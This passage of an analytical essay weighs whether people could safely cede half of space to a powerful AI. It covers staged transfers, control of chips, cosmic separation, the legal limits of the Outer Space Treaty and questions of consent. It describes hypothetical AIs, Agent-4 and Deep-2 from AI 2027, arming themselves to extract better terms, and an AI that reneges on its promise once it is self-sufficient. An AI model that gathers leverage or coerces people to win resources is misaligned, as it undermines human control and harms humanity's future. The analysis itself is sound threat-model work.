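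The two sides could instead carry out the agreement in stages. If a deal is worth 100 to each side and they complete it in 20 equal steps, a side that takes what the other hands over and withholds its own contribution can gain only about 5, and it loses whatever it would have gained from the remaining steps. But steps in space are unlikely to be equal. A single factory that can copy itself might one day outproduce Earth, so handing it over could mean handing over nearly everything. People could keep control of something the factory can't make, such as advanced chips, as Potapov suggests. That would work until the AI built a chip factory, and by then people would need another safeguard.

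The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so distant galaxies will eventually move permanently out of each other's reach. The proposal for an honourable AI describes separating the two halves in this way as desirable but perhaps impossible. If they were separated, neither side could ever harm the other, and it wouldn't matter whether the AI kept its word. But neighbouring groups of galaxies will stay within reach of each other for tens of billions of years, and the AI could leave a copy of itself behind. A defender of the idea could reply that separation doesn't have to be perfect, because even a few light years would make an attack slow and difficult.

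Staged transfers are most useful while the AI still needs people's chips, and distance is most useful once the AI is far away. In between, when the AI is self-sufficient but still close to Earth, people would have to rely on its character or on an enforcer, and both require them to build an AI they can trust.

### Who could give space away?

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which has 118 parties, bars countries from acquiring the Moon, a planet or any other part of space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or "by any other means" (Article II). Article I calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" and gives every country free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

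No government owns half of space, so none could legally give it to an AI. Governments could promise to stay out of the AI's half, but they couldn't take away other countries' right to go there. The Outer Space Treaty leaves more room for a deal about materials. Its rules on mining the Moon and asteroids are limited and ambiguous, according to Wikipedia's article on the treaty, and a 2015 US law already lets Americans own what they extract. An AI might get the right to use an asteroid's metal without owning the asteroid.

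Under the treaty, a country also keeps jurisdiction over its space objects and is liable for the damage they cause. If an AI left on an American spacecraft, the United States might have to pay for harm the AI did decades after the country lost control of it. Governments could change these rules, and any of them can withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice. A powerful AI could also ignore the treaty, which binds only the countries that joined it.

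Consent would still affect whether the deal lasted. A country that had never agreed to it might send its own machines into the AI's half, and the AI could reasonably conclude that people had broken their promise. In AI 2027, a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls Safer-4, and the White House knows the real terms. China's leaders agree to something they have misunderstood, and most other governments have no say. A UN General Assembly vote would provide much broader consent, but it couldn't represent people who haven't been born yet, who would lose the most.

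### What people would give up

Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries would lose almost nothing by giving up half of space. Half of the Milky Way still contains at least 50 billion stars, and people have not yet visited another planet. But someone who thinks the future should contain as many happy lives as possible would consider the deal a greater loss than any in history, though a smaller one than losing everything. In the follow-up scenario, people permanently lose three-quarters of what they could have had.

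The proposal for an honourable AI describes giving up half the universe as a fair exchange. One possible justification is that the value of resources grows with the logarithm of their quantity, so each halving loses the same amount of value. Going from a whole universe to half of one would then be no worse than going from two planets to one. But people could make only a few such deals before they had little left. If they gave half of what remained to each of ten AIs in turn, they would end up with less than a thousandth of the original.

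Each deal could also make the next one more likely. In the follow-up, Agent-4 and Deep-2 gather weapons partly to get better terms, and they end up with 75% of space. Any later AI that learned of this would have a reason to arm itself before negotiating. The deals Redwood describes are less prone to this problem because they reward AIs for helping while the AIs are still too weak to make serious threats.
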